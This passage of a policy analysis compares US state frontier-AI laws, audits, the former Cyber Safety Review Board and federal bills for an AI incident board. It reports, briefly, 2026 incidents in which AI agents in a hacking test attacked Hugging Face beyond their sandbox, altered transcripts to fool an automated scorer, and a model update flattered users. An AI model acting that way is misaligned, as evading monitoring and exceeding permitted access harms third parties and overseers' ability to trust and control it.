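| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and safety frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
| Built-in review | Yearly advice on which models and developers to cover, from 2027 | Yearly report that can suggest changes, from 2028; power to make rules | Yearly report that can suggest changes, from 2029 |

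In all three states, a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators secured a late concession of 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" standard. The standard probably matters more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had delayed its warnings because it wanted to understand the facts first, and under California's wording a company can argue that it has not discovered an incident until it understands them. In the other two states, the reporting period begins while the company is still unsure.

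Most of the incidents of 2026 were probably not reportable, so the deadline would not have applied to them. The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did anything like $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of reportable event could apply. Some agents altered their transcripts to fool the automated scorer, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. The exception for evaluations might not cover this, because ExploitGym was built to elicit hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the scorer was part of the test and not one of the company's controls, or that the behaviour did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 was already in force, but whether it required a report is arguable, and outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one in California, because the state exempts these reports from its public records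 law.

The Medicare breach is an easier case. None of the three laws would have required a report, however short the deadline, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI has described nothing that resembles deception of its own staff.

A report also gives only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend it later but does not have to, so a state could receive a few sentences in the first week and never learn the cause. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers are expected to submit a final report. State attorneys general can usually demand records when they suspect a violation, but they do so to enforce the law.

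The penalties are small for large frontier developers. California can fine them up to $1 million for failing to report, and Illinois can fine them up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither state's penalty clause applies to them.

### How experience can change the rules

The three laws require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but none prescribes a test. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

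This makes a company's own rules enforceable. If OpenAI wrote its ban on live internet access during frontier training into its framework, California could fine it for breaking the ban. OpenAI could still drop the ban, but it would have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. An outsider measuring revision time would then have a date and a stated reason, which were missing for most of the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. The framework must also describe what triggers an update, but the laws do not require that an incident be one of the triggers. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

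States can also learn from incidents, but slowly. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, 174 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. New York's first report is due 539 days after the attack began, and Illinois's 905 days after. Each legislature would then have to act.

California's review is the earliest and the narrowest. The department must advise on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. It has no mandate to review the definition of an incident, so even if officials concluded from the events of 2026 that developers should report every escape from a test, that recommendation would fall outside the review. The reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' laws.

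New York has a faster way than California to change its requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California relies on recommendations to the legislature, while New York grants regulatory authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that authority as broad, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says it belongs to the new office that will also receive the incident reports. Officials who read about a failure could therefore write a rule in response, for example on what a developer must disclose about its test environments, but they probably could not use a rule to widen the statute's definition of an incident.

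Legislatures can act quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Illinois senators began amending an older placeholder bill on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the result by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed it on 6 July. The whole process took 56 days, but the first audits are not due until 2028, so most of the delay comes after enactment.

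### What an auditor could see

The audit is the only part of these laws that gives an outsider access to a developer's files. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have nothing like it.

Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may insist that auditors work on its premises and may stop them from copying material or taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted version, so the auditor will normally know more than the state.

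Unlike an investigation, an audit checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency. Incident reports fall under a separate section. An auditor would still look at how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover it, and could find that staff had ignored an alert the framework required them to escalate. But an auditor who found full compliance would have no reason to ask why an agent had attacked someone. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop, and an auditor would find no violation in that advice if the framework left the decision to them.

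The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids them from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. It requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but doesn't specify who judges this.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 address that gap. AB 1405, as introduced, sets up a public register for AI auditors. Auditors enrol with a state agency, which also takes complaints about their conduct. SB 813, as introduced, lets the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification is voluntary, and a certified developer gains some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. That protection gives developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Both the register and the designation process would help investigators indirectly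 by creating a pool of people whose qualifications the state had already examined.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for an AI investigation board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which dealt with computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies. It began work in February 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with part-time members from government and private companies.

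The board had no subpoena power. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to establish the board by law and let it compel evidence, but Congress did neither. The board's choice of cases also raised doubts about its independence. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which the government's defences had failed, but it began with a flaw in widely used free software and never reviewed SolarWinds.

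The board's best work was its investigation of a breach at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June because it paid for extra logs that many other customers did not have. The board published its report on 2 April 2024, 292 days after the discovery. It concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

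The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct its public explanation. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key. It later found no evidence for the theory's central step, but amended the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins also needed correcting, but Anthropic did that itself within weeks.

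Microsoft did not have to follow any of the board's 25 recommendations, but it adopted those that applied to it. It tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee for every issue the board had raised. This is good evidence that a board without regulatory power can change a company's practices, but weaker evidence that a board can do without subpoenas, because a company with less to lose could have declined to answer. Microsoft sold the government much of its email service, the victims included senior officials, and Congress was watching.

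On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS issued a memo ending the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. This stopped the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, which it never finished.

### Two proposals for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the case for the bill is that AI companies largely run the inquiries into break-ins by their own models, which gives them a conflict of interest. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican from Texas, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. DiMolfetta's Nextgov article *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and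 AI review board* (2026) links the timing of that bill to a series of technology outages.

| | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate federal body; president appoints five members and the Senate confirms them | Part of CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS |
| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; sponsors have announced no subpoena power |
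| Scope | Major cyber incidents, near misses, weaknesses across sectors, failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
| Opening a case | Board's decision | Majority vote, under published criteria |
| Confidentiality | Public reports; anonymous near-miss reports | Rules to protect sensitive material |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

Markey's board would be much better protected from the people it might criticise than a board inside CISA, which helps to defend federal networks and would have to answer for some of the failures the board examined. Senate confirmation does not guarantee independence, since the White House removed the NTSB's vice chair in 2025. But both boards would be created by statute, so no department could abolish either by memo, as DHS did with another board in 2025.

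Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would decide by majority vote whether to investigate each case, so it could avoid embarrassing ones, as the earlier board avoided SolarWinds. Nobody can accuse the NTSB of this in civil aviation, where it must investigate every accident. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, lists published selection criteria and regular oversight by Congress among the bill's provisions. These would at least make a decision not to investigate easier to challenge.

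The largest difference is the power to compel evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ROOT CAUSE Act has rules on access to information, but rules for handling information are of little use if a company provides none. With subpoenas, Markey's board could have obtained the records from the week after 13 July that OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood's inquiry. It could also have asked Irregular, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions and compared their answers. It is less clear that a subpoena for documents and testimony would let investigators run a model. A bill for AI incidents should expressly grant this power, as the EU's implementing regulation does.

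Both bills are about cybersecurity, so neither board could have investigated other kinds of incident, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. According to ExecutiveGov, Markey's board would examine federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the board's authority to investigate the year's best-known AI attack would depend on how it interpreted "particularly". The near-miss provision is broader and would let the board study an agent that escaped from a test but was caught before it did any damage.

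Neither ExecutiveGov's account nor Infosecurity Magazine's mentions any duty to answer the board's recommendations. This looks like an oversight worth correcting. The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days. Under a similar clause, an AI developer would only have to write a letter saying whether it will change a test and, if not, why.

### An exception large enough for Hugging Face

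Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would require leading companies to build the means to shut down or slow their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

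Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two problems with the bill. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that the company offers to others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

A few of the agents ran on a public model, so the bill might still cover them. The testing exception is a bigger obstacle. The sponsors could argue that the incident happened outside the test because Hugging Face's servers were never part of it, while OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a test. SB 53 has a narrower exception, which excludes only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Congress could avoid this dispute by excluding behaviour only while it stays within the systems the testers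 have permission to use.

The bill's revenue test could also exempt new models when they are least understood. The bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If each model counts as a separate system, a new model would have no earnings from that year and would be exempt. This problem does not arise if "system" means a whole service, such as ChatGPT.

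The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defines incidents much more broadly. It keeps the four events in the state laws but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control would each count by itself. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by a writer who is not a lawyer, this means that any escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", but this interpretation is plausible, and it would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the four incidents at Anthropic and probably the Medicare breach.

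| Event in 2026 | State laws | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably excluded as structured testing | Probably reportable |
| Claude's break-ins during hacking tests | Probably not reportable | Probably excluded as structured testing | Probably reportable |
| Medicare portal breach | Not reportable | Depends on whether the run was a test and the model was on offer | Probably reportable |

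The FRONTIER Act also links incidents to tests more directly than any other American proposal. The largest developers would need an assessment from a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how it will keep its benchmarks and methods up to date as the technology changes. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved proved inadequately safe and it had not warned of the defect. A serious incident involving an approved model would threaten the verifier's business, so the verifier would have a strong reason to update its tests, but it might also be tempted to explain the incident away. The department would review its own rules on safety frameworks at least once a year.

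In exchange, the bill as introduced would limit states' authority by barring them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Because of the word "new", it is arguable whether this would affect the three existing state laws, but it would plainly make it harder for a state to amend its definition after an incident. On 19 November Trahan circulated a summary of a different approach, under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. All three state laws already let developers meet their reporting duties through an equivalent federal requirement, and Illinois requires that it include an audit.

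None of the federal bills was close to becoming law at the beginning of December 2026.

| Bill | Introduced | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | 23 July 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | July 2026 | Introduced; no bill text for Trahan's revision by 26 November |
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | September 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |
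| ROOT CAUSE Act | 18 November 2026 | Introduced in the House |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460 | May 2025 | In a House committee, which had not begun to amend it |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu hopes his will pass before then. He will have more influence afterwards, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

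### Objections to a board

A new board would add to the number of government bodies that a developer has to deal with after an incident. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face met the legal definitions in 2027, the developer might have to report it to three states and the EU, while also answering questions from the FTC and a senator. Neither board bill would remove any of these duties. The board would not duplicate the work of the other American bodies, even if it requested the same files, because none of them has the job of finding the cause and publishing it. Still, a developer's engineers have limited time in the week after an incident. Congress could reduce the burden by letting the board receive copies of the state reports and take the lead on technical evidence, as the NTSB does.

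A board might collect sensitive evidence that could leak, such as transcripts of successful attacks, details of unreleased models and victims' data. The government has not always kept its data secure. In October 2026, Nextgov reported a leak of contact details and job information for DHS staff. The best safeguard is for the board to hold as little evidence as possible. Its investigators could read files on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. If the board could issue subpoenas, investigators would not have to let the company decide how long they could stay.

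Companies may also report less if they expect a public inquiry. Lawyers already work to keep findings about data breaches out of writing, so this worry is well founded. Markey proposes a voluntary, anonymous channel for reporting near misses. Anonymity works well in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a reader could often guess which of them had written a report about a particular kind of agent. The same problem will limit the yearly summaries that the states must publish, since removing enough detail to hide the company may leave too little to improve anyone's test.

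Protection from lawsuits would probably encourage candour more than anonymity would. The ROOT CAUSE board would not assign liability, but that alone would not stop a plaintiff from quoting its report in court. Either bill could borrow the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. Illinois has made the problem worse by sending incident reports directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the act. This gives engineers who help draft the reports a reason to be less candid.

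The hardest objection to answer is that the board might not find qualified staff. A federal audit cited by ExecutiveGov found that 73 of 82 AI uses at the Department of Agriculture lacked authorisation to operate, so some agencies are struggling even to keep track of the AI they use. The House Republicans who back the ROOT CAUSE Act introduced a companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, which would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of these specialists, as they might in the EU.

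Presidential appointments could delay the board by years. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 with much the same design as Markey's proposed board, including five Senate-confirmed members and no regulatory power, and it did not begin work until 1998. An AI board with the same delay would open in 2034. But an investigation does not need a large agency. Three outside researchers, with extensive help from AI, produced the main public account of the Hugging Face attack. A board could begin with a small permanent staff and standing contracts with groups such as METR, provided that the bill lets the staff start work before the Senate has confirmed all five members.
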